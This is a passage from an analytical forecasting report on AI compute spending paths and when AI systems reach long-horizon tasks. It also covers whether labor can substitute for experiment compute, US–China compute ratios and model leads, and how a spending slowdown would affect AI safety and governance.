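| Path | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2030 | Stock growth, 2028 | Stock growth, 2029 | Stock growth, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than trend | $2.6T | $7.5T | 2.3× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| Trend continues | $2.2T | $4.3T | 2.1× | 1.9× | 1.9× |
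| Flat after 2027 | $1.5T | $1.5T | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| Cut by half after 2027 | $0.8T | $0.8T | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.3× |

To estimate the leading developers' compute from the world's stock, suppose OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their compute through the end of 2027. Their combined share of the stock would rise from about 18% at the end of 2025 to about 41%. After that, suppose their share stays constant, so their compute grows as fast as the stock.

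On all four paths, AI systems reach month-long tasks in September 2027, before the paths separate. By the end of 2027 the horizon is about 350 hours. The dates for longer tasks depend on the path and on *s*.

| Path | One working year, *s* = 100% | One working year, *s* = 50% | Ten working years, *s* = 100% | Ten working years, *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than trend | April 2029 | December 2028 | December 2030 | March 2030 |
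| Trend continues | June 2029 | December 2028 | August 2031 | May 2030 |
| Flat after 2027 | early 2030 | January 2029 | early 2034 | August 2030 |
| Cut by half after 2027 | June 2031 | March 2029 | mid-2036 | November 2030 |

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI systems would reach year-long tasks in October 2028. Even the trend path reaches them later, because its compute grows only about twofold a year after 2027.

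Halving spending delays AI's ability to do year-long tasks by 24 months relative to the trend path if all progress depends on compute growth, and by about three months if half of it does. Faster spending brings that ability forward very little in either case, partly because the faster path is only about 20% above the trend in 2028, while the halved path is more than 60% below it. The faster path could not go much higher, because its compute purchases already grow 2.2-fold a year, the most that Dean thought chip suppliers could manage.

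### Can labor replace experiment compute?

Economists describe this question with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor (*L*) and experiment compute (*E*) matter equally, research output is

> (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 0, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labor alone adds nothing. When σ is 1, output is the square root of the product of labor and compute, so it keeps rising without limit as labor grows. The table gives the gain in research output when labor grows and experiment compute stays fixed.

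| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the most direct attempt to measure σ at AI companies, got opposite results from two models. In its baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ is about zero. The two differ in what they count as an experiment. If researchers can test ideas on small AI models, a fixed number of chips can run as many experiments as before. If an idea has to work at nearly the size of the largest current AI model before anyone can trust it, each test needs more compute as AI models grow, however clever the researchers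 are. The paper had little data on research compute or wages, and its results are too weak to show which account is right.

The events of 2026 are better evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside training compute. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress has to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
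2. Labor is only one input to algorithmic progress. If σ is 1 and the inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for some uncertainty in the first step, that is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This raises the estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The agreement is weaker evidence about σ than it looks, because the calculation assumes that σ is 1. If labor really is 12 times as productive and algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the formula above gives a σ of about 0.7 to 0.85. That rules out a σ near zero but leaves the ceiling on the research speed-up almost unknown, because unlimited labor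 would speed up research about 5 times at a σ of 0.7 and about 50 times at 0.85.

Davidson also thinks compute may hold research back later, and adds that many algorithmic advances may appear only when developers train larger models than before. If so, a spending cut would also prevent some of these advances. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

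A small trial in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how quickly AI is adding research labor. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial was a pilot on a single task whose tests presumably take little time or compute, so it has little bearing on research that needs huge experiments.

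#### Limits to working in parallel

Even if labor could replace compute, a company might be unable to use enough labor at once to do so. Two research teams doing the same work produce one result, as Trammell (2026) points out in the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Models of AI takeoff usually assume that this is always possible.

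Trammell sees two bottlenecks in AI research. Training runs and experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps, and more chips allow more runs side by side without making any one of them shorter. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's plans and learn from each other's results. The tools that let them do so, such as Anthropic's teams of agents, are a technology that has to improve too. What follows depends on how fast it improves:

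- If it keeps up with the growth in research labor and compute, the limit never matters.
- If it falls behind those inputs but still outpaces AI technology in general, progress accelerates, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without further acceleration.

Suppose that a company can usefully employ four times its present research effort, that this limit doubles every year, and that its supply of AI labor doubles every three months. The supply reaches the limit after eight months. From then on, useful research effort doubles only once a year, even if the company runs more agents.

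Nobody has measured how fast the real limit on useful parallel work is rising. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and observing when extra agents stop helping. Automated researchers could partly get around the limit by becoming better at research rather than more numerous. If the limit binds, a shortfall or overshoot in spending matters less, because much of what extra chips add is more parallel work.

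#### Software-only acceleration

At the opposite extreme, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this loop with a fixed stock of physical compute, so effective compute rises only through better software. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, the point in dispute, so it cannot settle whether the loop would run in practice.

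If software-only acceleration makes each doubling of the horizon take 10% less time than the last, AI systems reach year-long tasks in about 17 months instead of 22, around the end of April 2028. The four spending paths separate only four months before then, so they would give nearly the same date. Davidson regards the evidence for lasting acceleration as real but not overwhelming, and expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without lasting acceleration.

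For now, it makes sense to report dates for both *s* = 100% and *s* = 50%. Averaging the two cases gives a delay of about 13 months for year-long tasks if spending is halved, which is not the delay expected in either case.

### When the cut comes

The effect of a given cut depends heavily on when it happens. The table shows the effect of halving spending in different years, assuming that spending follows the trend until the cut and that all progress depends on compute growth.

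| Spending halves in | AI systems reach year-long tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | June 2031 | 24 months |
| 2029 | February 2030 | about 8 months |
| 2030 or later | June 2029 | none |

A spending cut cannot delay a capability that has already arrived. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, based on observations made in September, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so a Superhuman AI Researcher probably still lay ahead then. If Lifland and colleagues are right that one will arrive in 2027, a cut in 2028 would come too late to delay it. The cut would still limit how many copies of the new system its developer could run and how many experiments they could do.

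The table gives the year compute purchases fall, which may be well after a company decides to spend less. Large sites consist of several buildings that go up in phases, as Epoch AI notes, so a company can finish the ones under way and cancel the rest. Crusoe, a data center developer, expected its campus in Abilene, Texas, to take two years from the start of construction to reach 1.2 gigawatts. If finishing buildings already under way delays the fall in compute purchases by a year, a decision in 2028 to halve spending would have the effect shown in the 2029 row.

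A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the remaining doublings happen after it starts. On the halved path with *s* = 100%, year-long tasks arrive two years later than on the trend path, and ten-year tasks almost five years later. Delays also grow if a forecaster discounts benchmark horizons by the five doublings that separate them from OpenAI's internal figure in Naam's comparison. Month-long tasks are then 7.7 doublings away instead of 2.6, and falling from fourfold to twofold compute growth would delay them by as much as 28 months instead of 9.5.

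Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that each increase in compute adds less to the horizon than the one before, the delay they calculated for week-long tasks under OpenAI's 2025 spending projection rose from two years to seven. AI systems can now nearly complete tasks of that length, so the dates are obsolete, but the direction of the effect still holds.

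### What an overbuild leaves behind

Spending may fall after an overbuild, which leaves companies with more chips than paying customers need. Most of the surplus chips will keep running because operating expenses are a small share of their total cost. By the Epoch AI figures used earlier, a typical data center costs about 81 cents an hour per H100-equivalent, of which only about 9 cents is operating expenses. An owner who already has the building and chips therefore loses less by renting them out at 20 cents an hour than by switching them off.

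Leading developers could then take over capacity that other companies had built. Suppose spending halves in 2028 and OpenAI and Anthropic respond by renting idle chips, so that their share of the world's compute rises from 41% to 61% that year. The world's stock grows 1.4-fold and their share grows 1.5-fold, so their compute grows 2.1-fold, the same as on the trend path. In 2029 their compute grows only 1.4-fold, because their share cannot keep rising that fast. With *s* = 100%, AI would reach year-long tasks in January 2030, so renting idle chips cuts the delay from 24 months to about seven.

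That is close to the best case, because it requires the developers to have money when the rest of the industry is cutting back. They might have it if the overbuild came from weak demand among ordinary businesses for their own AI projects. If the overbuild came from disappointing sales of the leading models, OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the companies short of cash, and some of the idle chips would be theirs. Google and Meta could adjust more easily, since they own most of their chips and could move them from serving customers to research.

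The relief also shrinks as chips age. If owners retire chips after four years, the world's stock on the halved path grows 1.2-fold in 2030 but only 1.1-fold in 2031, when they retire the large purchases of 2027.

There is little sign yet that companies have built too much. In April 2026 Axios reported that even record capital spending was not providing enough compute to meet demand, and Microsoft's finance chief still described a shortage in October. Rental prices are probably the earliest warning. Slowing spending combined with rising prices suggests a supply shortage, whereas falling prices and idle chips suggest an overbuild.

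### A fall in share prices is not yet a fall in investment

Share prices can drop sharply while companies keep building, because a company that pays for data centers out of its own profits does not need investors' approval every quarter.

This protection is weaker than it was. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) forecast in June that the large cloud companies' capex would overtake their operating cash flow by the end of the year. If a crash cut Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft off from outside money completely in 2027, they could still spend what their operations brought in, provided they paid nothing to shareholders. Using the earlier estimate of $690 billion, that would be 31% less than the expected $1 trillion and only a little below their 2026 level. Developers that lose money, like OpenAI, would have to cut back sooner.

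A forecaster should therefore estimate both the probability of a crash in AI shares and the probability that such a crash would halve investment. Someone who puts these at 40% and 25% should give the halved-investment path a 10% probability. Giving it 40% would assume that every crash halves investment.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count algorithmic progress twice. METR's time-horizon trend is measured on released models, so it already includes better algorithms and whatever help AI gave in finding them. Suppose a forecaster takes the 3.6-month doubling time and adds a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the horizon grows with the square root of effective compute, as it did in Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, the double counting adds 0.8 doublings a year and wrongly shortens the forecast for year-long tasks from 22 months to 18.

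Forecasters can make the same mistake with cost figures. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall, so multiplying the 13-fold figure by the yearly improvement in hardware price-performance counts the hardware gains twice.

Compute can keep growing after spending falls, though some forecasters treat a slowdown as a stop. On the halved path, the world's compute stock still grows 2.5-fold in the three years after 2027. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect progress to stop when frontier developers' compute growth slows, since they can keep training new models on a fixed amount of compute. Halving spending does not necessarily halve the growth rate. In the four-path table, growth in 2028 drops from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold, which cuts the logarithmic growth rate by a little more than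 half, but that match is a coincidence. Even holding spending flat lowers the rate by about a fifth in 2028 and a third in 2029.

The last error is mistaking higher prices for more compute. Suppose spending grows 41% in 2028, as on the trend path, but shortages make compute 20% more expensive, when each dollar was expected to buy 30% more. The world's stock of compute would grow about 1.7-fold, slightly less than the 1.8-fold growth on the flat path at normal prices. A forecaster who tracked only spending would miss this shortfall.

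Chip counts help to avoid this. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power rose faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. That is more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The estimate does not depend on what anyone paid for the chips.

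## Forecasting the American and Chinese shares of compute

Spending projections can also help predict which country will lead in AI. Forecasters estimate how much compute each country will have, then convert the difference into a lead in months. For the United States and China, estimating compute from spending is the hardest step, because companies in the two countries can't buy the same chips at the same prices.

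Chinese companies spend about a sixth as much on AI as American ones. Rhodium Group surveyed 13 Chinese companies for *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) and expects their AI capex to double to $139 billion in 2026 and reach $193 billion in 2027. It estimates American data center investment at about $800 billion in 2026. If the five largest American firms spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, as Goldman Sachs expects, the ratio will still be about a sixth.

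Whether Chinese or American capex appears to be growing faster depends on the period chosen. The bank Jefferies calculated that the capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rose 105% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 88% for the three largest American cloud businesses, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Over the last four quarters, the Chinese companies' capex grew 30% and the American companies' 76%.

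Chinese companies may also find it harder to pay for continued growth. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American companies have the same problem but cover it by selling bonds, which Chinese AI companies have not yet done. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending, and that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" in the long run. DeepSeek's founder says the company cannot afford to train the largest models, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026).

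### Why a comparison in dollars misleads

**Chinese chips give less compute per dollar.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the computing power of an Nvidia H100 and costs around $20,000. That is about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $15,000 for Nvidia's GB200, so a dollar spent on the GB200 buys about 2.7 times as much compute. With 4-bit arithmetic, which many companies use to run models, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much compute per dollar as the 950DT.

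If Chinese chips cost three times as much per unit of compute as American chips, and companies in both countries spend the same share of their capex on hardware, the sixfold gap in spending becomes an eighteenfold gap in compute.

| What Chinese companies buy in 2026 | American compute purchases ÷ Chinese purchases |
|---|---|
| Only Nvidia chips, at American prices | 5.8 |
| Half Nvidia chips, half domestic chips (by spending) | 8.6 |
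| Only domestic chips | 17 |

The gap is smaller for some uses. Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is answering users. Training is harder on Huawei's chips because their software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

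American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese companies can buy, however much they spend. Huawei should make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth around $30 billion at $20,000 each. If Chinese companies spend 65% of their $139 billion on hardware, that comes to about $90 billion. The $60 billion not spent on Huawei's chips would have to go to smaller Chinese chip designers, foreign chips or other equipment.

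The Chinese government also restricts chip purchases. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so approving the imports would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's compute without any change in American policy.

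**Chinese developers also rent compute abroad.** A company that rents chips in Malaysia records the rent as an operating expense, not as capex. Nobody outside the cloud providers knows how much compute Chinese firms rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. A rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

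**Smugglers bring chips into China that no company reports buying.** In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. That would buy about 550,000 H100-equivalents at $20,000 each, or fewer if buyers paid more than American customers do.

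Chinese state funding goes mostly to chip production. Rhodium Group expects even more aggressive state investment to stay focused on chips, so the extra money would raise China's compute only after new factories open. Under ordinary accounting, capex also leaves out some AI spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI prepayments, which it recorded under operating cash flow and not in its capex of 59 billion yuan.

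### How much compute each country has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips, but they are weaker on average.

A different method gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and rented capacity. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding these to the roughly one million that Chinese companies owned legally gives China between 7% and 13% of the 20 million sold worldwide,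 which is consistent with the 10% figure.

About 2 million H100-equivalents is therefore a reasonable estimate for China at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

The smuggling estimate may be too low. Nanos and colleagues say more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If these were all as efficient as the GB200, they would amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, though part of the difference between this figure and the smuggling estimate may be chips that arrived in 2026.

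Data center power is a poor substitute for chip counts. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and find more than 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3. But these totals include data centers that run ordinary servers, and other published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

### Projections for 2028 and 2030

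AI 2027, the scenario that used Dean's spending path, gave China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, close to the 10% Epoch AI measured. In the scenario, the Chinese government then directs almost half of the country's compute to a single developer, which makes up for part of the shortage.

In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), Anthropic describes two possible outcomes:

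- **A commanding American lead.** The United States closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing.
- **A close race.** The gaps stay open or the United States loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them widely in its economy and military.

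Anthropic gives neither of these illustrations a probability. It also competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends. Its evidence on compute is easier to check. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study in which tighter controls give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

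Epoch AI's independent estimate for 2026 is similar, with Huawei making 880,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

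The table uses these figures to give a rough projection of China's total compute stock. It starts from 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, on the assumption that Huawei makes about 1 million a year through 2028 and other Chinese designers make about half that number. On the central spending path, the world's stock reaches about 280 million at the end of 2028, of which the United States is assumed to hold 75%.

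| What China has by the end of 2028 | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | American ÷ Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips and domestic production | 6.5M | 2% | 32 |
| The same, plus 3 million imported H200s | 9.5M | 3% | 22 |
| Domestic production, plus ten times as much smuggled memory as domestic memory in 2028 | 16.5M | 6% | 13 |
| Enough to keep today's 10% share | 28M | 10% | 7.5 |

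The smuggling in the third row would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls it implausibly large. China would therefore need large imports of finished chips, in addition to domestic ones, to keep a 10% share. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

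Chinese production could grow much faster by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if China's memory makers expand 18-fold from the end of 2026. That would be only about 5% of the compute that companies would buy in 2030 on the central path.

The main weakness of all these projections is the lack of Chinese data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds and omits China from its chart of planned capacity through 2030, because it has too little information. The table also omits China's rented compute, which could be large.

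### Converting a compute ratio into months

A forecaster can express a compute ratio as the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. If both countries' compute grows by the same factor each year, the formula is:

> lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

A country with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about 20 months to reach the rival's current level if its compute grows fourfold a year (12 × 2.30 ÷ 1.39), and about 40 months if it grows twofold. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, China would need about 20 months to reach America's current compute, which is about seven times its own.

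This 20-month lead in compute is also a 20-month lead in AI capability only if the follower has to discover better algorithms with its own chips. In that case, it can run only as many experiments as the leader ran 20 months earlier, so its algorithms are also 20 months behind. If the leader's methods spread immediately, the follower trains with the same algorithms on fewer chips. It still has a sevenfold deficit in effective compute, but effective compute grows faster than compute, so that deficit equals fewer than 20 months of growth.

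The table compares the two cases, assuming algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| American ÷ Chinese compute | Compute grows 4× a year, separate research | Compute grows 4× a year, shared methods | Compute grows 2× a year, separate research | Compute grows 2× a year, shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 months | 8 months | 28 months | 11 months |
| 7 | 17 months | 9 months | 34 months | 13 months |
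| 10 | 20 months | 11 months | 40 months | 15 months |
| 20 | 26 months | 14 months | 52 months | 20 months |

Sharing methods roughly halves the lead when compute grows fourfold a year, and it matters even more when compute grows slowly.

### Why Chinese models are closer than the ratio implies

The observed gap between the best American and Chinese models is much shorter than 20 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that puts Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, four months behind the American frontier. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap shrank to a record low of 6% in June 2026, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi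 K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July, could reduce the gap to weeks.

Other tests show a wider gap. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The size of the lead therefore depends on what forecasters measure. These comparisons also cover only released models, and a company may have a better one that it uses internally.

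Even so, a four-month gap is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, four months of progress multiplies effective compute by about 2.1. The ratio of American to Chinese physical compute is about 7, so Chinese developers are making up a factor of about 3 in other ways, even after allowing for shared methods.

Part of the explanation is that individual developers train models, and American compute is spread across several leading developers and many other uses. If one Chinese developer used a quarter of China's 2 million H100-equivalents (an illustrative share), OpenAI would have 3.5 times as much compute. If the two also shared methods, the Chinese developer would be a little under seven months behind.

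Open models help Chinese developers learn from each other. When a company publishes a model and describes its methods, competitors do not have to repeat the experiments. This helps American companies too, but companies that are behind gain more from others' discoveries because they have less compute to make their own.

Distillation probably accounts for much of the rest. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it benefits from some of the research behind the stronger model without paying for it. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. It is hard to measure how many months distillation saves, and American companies have a reason to emphasize its role. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake competitors, because it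 requires a better model to copy.

Rented and smuggled chips may also explain some of the gap. If China had access to 4 million H100-equivalents instead of 2 million, the ratio would fall from 7 to about 3.5.

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) predicted that China would likely match American models in 2025 while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. The prediction about models was too early, but the one about compute has held up. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, so two countries with equally good models but a sevenfold difference in compute would not get the same economic or military benefit from them.

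### If American spending falls short or runs ahead

With slower growth, a given compute ratio represents a lead of more months, but China also has more time to reduce the ratio. Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese spending slows too.

Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute at the end of 2027, and American compute then follows the spending paths used earlier for the world's stock of compute. China's compute grows 1.9-fold a year, about as fast as the world's on the trend path, unless China's spending is cut. The last column shows how long China would need, at its own growth rate, to reach the American level of 2030.

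| American spending after 2027 | Chinese spending | Compute ratio, end of 2030 | China's compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than trend | Unchanged | 16 | 52 months |
| Trend continues | Unchanged | 11 | 45 months |
| Cut by half | Unchanged | 3.7 | 25 months |
| Cut by half | Cut by half | 10 | 89 months |

Compared with the trend, a shortfall that affects only American companies cuts China's lag in compute by almost half, while a shortfall in both countries nearly doubles it. An overshoot adds only seven months, because chip suppliers can't grow much faster than they do on the trend path. The lag in models would be shorter in every case, because methods spread.

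If falling AI share prices cause a slowdown, it seems more likely to affect both countries than only the United States. Rhodium Group thinks that Chinese expansion depends on equity markets, and Chinese companies have little AI revenue to fund it instead. China also depends on imported chips. With only domestic production, its compute would grow much less than 1.9-fold a year, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise even on the trend path.

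An American overbuild could also help China. If American companies had idle chips and rental prices were falling, Chinese developers would be obvious customers. Export controls would then matter more than they do now, when Chinese companies have to compete with American ones for scarce capacity.

### Whether to build a strategy on the lead

Supporters of tighter controls argue that the compute ratio is one of the few parts of the race that governments can change. The projections for 2028 support this, since China's share ranges from 2% to 10%, depending mostly on imported chips and smuggled memory. There are also early signs that the November rule on renting is having an effect. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI, a Chinese startup, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot AI has warned that the time between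 its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Moonshot has an interest in exaggerating the damage, but Z.AI's delay is harder to fake.

Anthropic adds that a larger lead would be good for safety. It thinks a close race pressures companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate, while a large lead would make productive talks with China more likely.

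The main objection is that the lead in models may be too short to use. If a government expected a 20-month lead and planned to spend a year of it on safety testing, but the real lead was four months, the plan would put China ahead. A strategy that relies on the lead could also fail because of leaks. In AI 2027, China closes most of the gap by stealing the leading American model, which chip restrictions would not prevent.

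Critics also say that controls speed up China's own chip industry. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia to domestic suppliers because of the new rule, and Tencent is considering moving up to half. Epoch AI describes how this could help Huawei, since developers forced to use its chips will find problems and help fix them. The money can't raise Huawei's production much soon, though, because a memory shortage is already limiting it. Anthropic points out that China's main programs to build a chip industry began years before the controls. The critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2028.

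With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the elevenfold American advantage in compute that Anthropic cites amounts to a lead of 24 months if China has to do all its own research and 13 months if methods spread freely. This nearly matches Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. But if Chinese developers keep making up a further factor of 3, as they seem to do now, the lead is only about six months. Tighter chip controls alone are therefore unlikely to produce the lead in Anthropic's first scenario. Governments and companies would also have to stop most distillation and theft, which may be harder than tracking chips.

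Forecasters should report the compute ratio and the model lead separately. For 2028, a compute ratio between 10 and 30 and a model lead of 4 to 12 months are a reasonable starting point, with the longer leads used only if distillation becomes much harder. Chinese releases in 2027 will test these estimates. If the November rule works and American models keep improving at their present pace, the four-month gap should widen noticeably by the end of that year. If it does not, Chinese developers have probably found other ways to get compute, or need less of it than the ratio suggests, and a plan that relies on a long American lead would be hard to defend.

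## What a spending slowdown would change for AI safety and governance

A fall in AI spending would also affect people working on AI safety and the governments that regulate AI. The effects depend on whether compute growth slows or share prices fall, since either can happen without the other. For example, delays in opening power plants could slow compute growth while share prices hold up, and companies could keep building with the money they already have during a share price crash.

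| Consequence | What would cause it |
|---|---|
| More time to prepare | Slower compute growth |
| Less money for safety work | A market crash |
| Weaker companies, cuts to safety staff, researchers looking for work | A market crash |
| Warnings about rapid progress lose credibility | Mostly both together |
| An opening to pass limits on AI companies | A market crash, though it helps only if dangerous systems are still some way off |

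### More time, if the delay is real

By the earlier estimate, halving spending in 2028 would delay AI systems that can do year-long tasks by three months to two years. A two-year delay would give legislators one more full term of the US Congress, but three months might not be enough to pass a bill.

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in August 2026 that not much could stop or significantly slow AI. He expects AI models to keep improving even if one or more AI companies go bankrupt, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst.

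There is some evidence that AI infrastructure spending can hold up through large market losses. In July 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, lost $35 billion in two weeks. At the time, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $720 billion in 2026, and in October they still did. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gave an older example in 2024 when he wrote about what a crash would mean for AI safety. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, but the largest cloud companies cut their capex by only 3% the next year and then raised it by 56%.

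The dot-com crash is a weaker comparison. One reader of Todd's essay argues that growing investment drives progress in AI by paying for both chips and researchers, so a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The infrastructure left after a crash would also be useful for less time. In *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the AI policy publication Transformer points out that the ducts telecom companies dug for their cables last for decades, while an AI data center may have a useful life of only three to five years. Transformer concludes that a crash would probably delay AGI and that almost no forecasts allow for one.

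Cowen's argument probably holds for a crash in 2027, because most of the compute for that year is already under construction. It is less convincing for a crash in the 2030s, when companies would have to replace the chips they are buying now.

How long a crash would delay AI progress may also depend on its cause. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), sees a clear possibility that AI research will meet an unforeseen difficulty and that a financial crash will follow, though he thinks this unlikely. The technical problem would then cause the delay, which could outlast any cut in spending. A crash that starts with high interest rates or worries about debt would not create such a technical problem.

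### Less money for safety work

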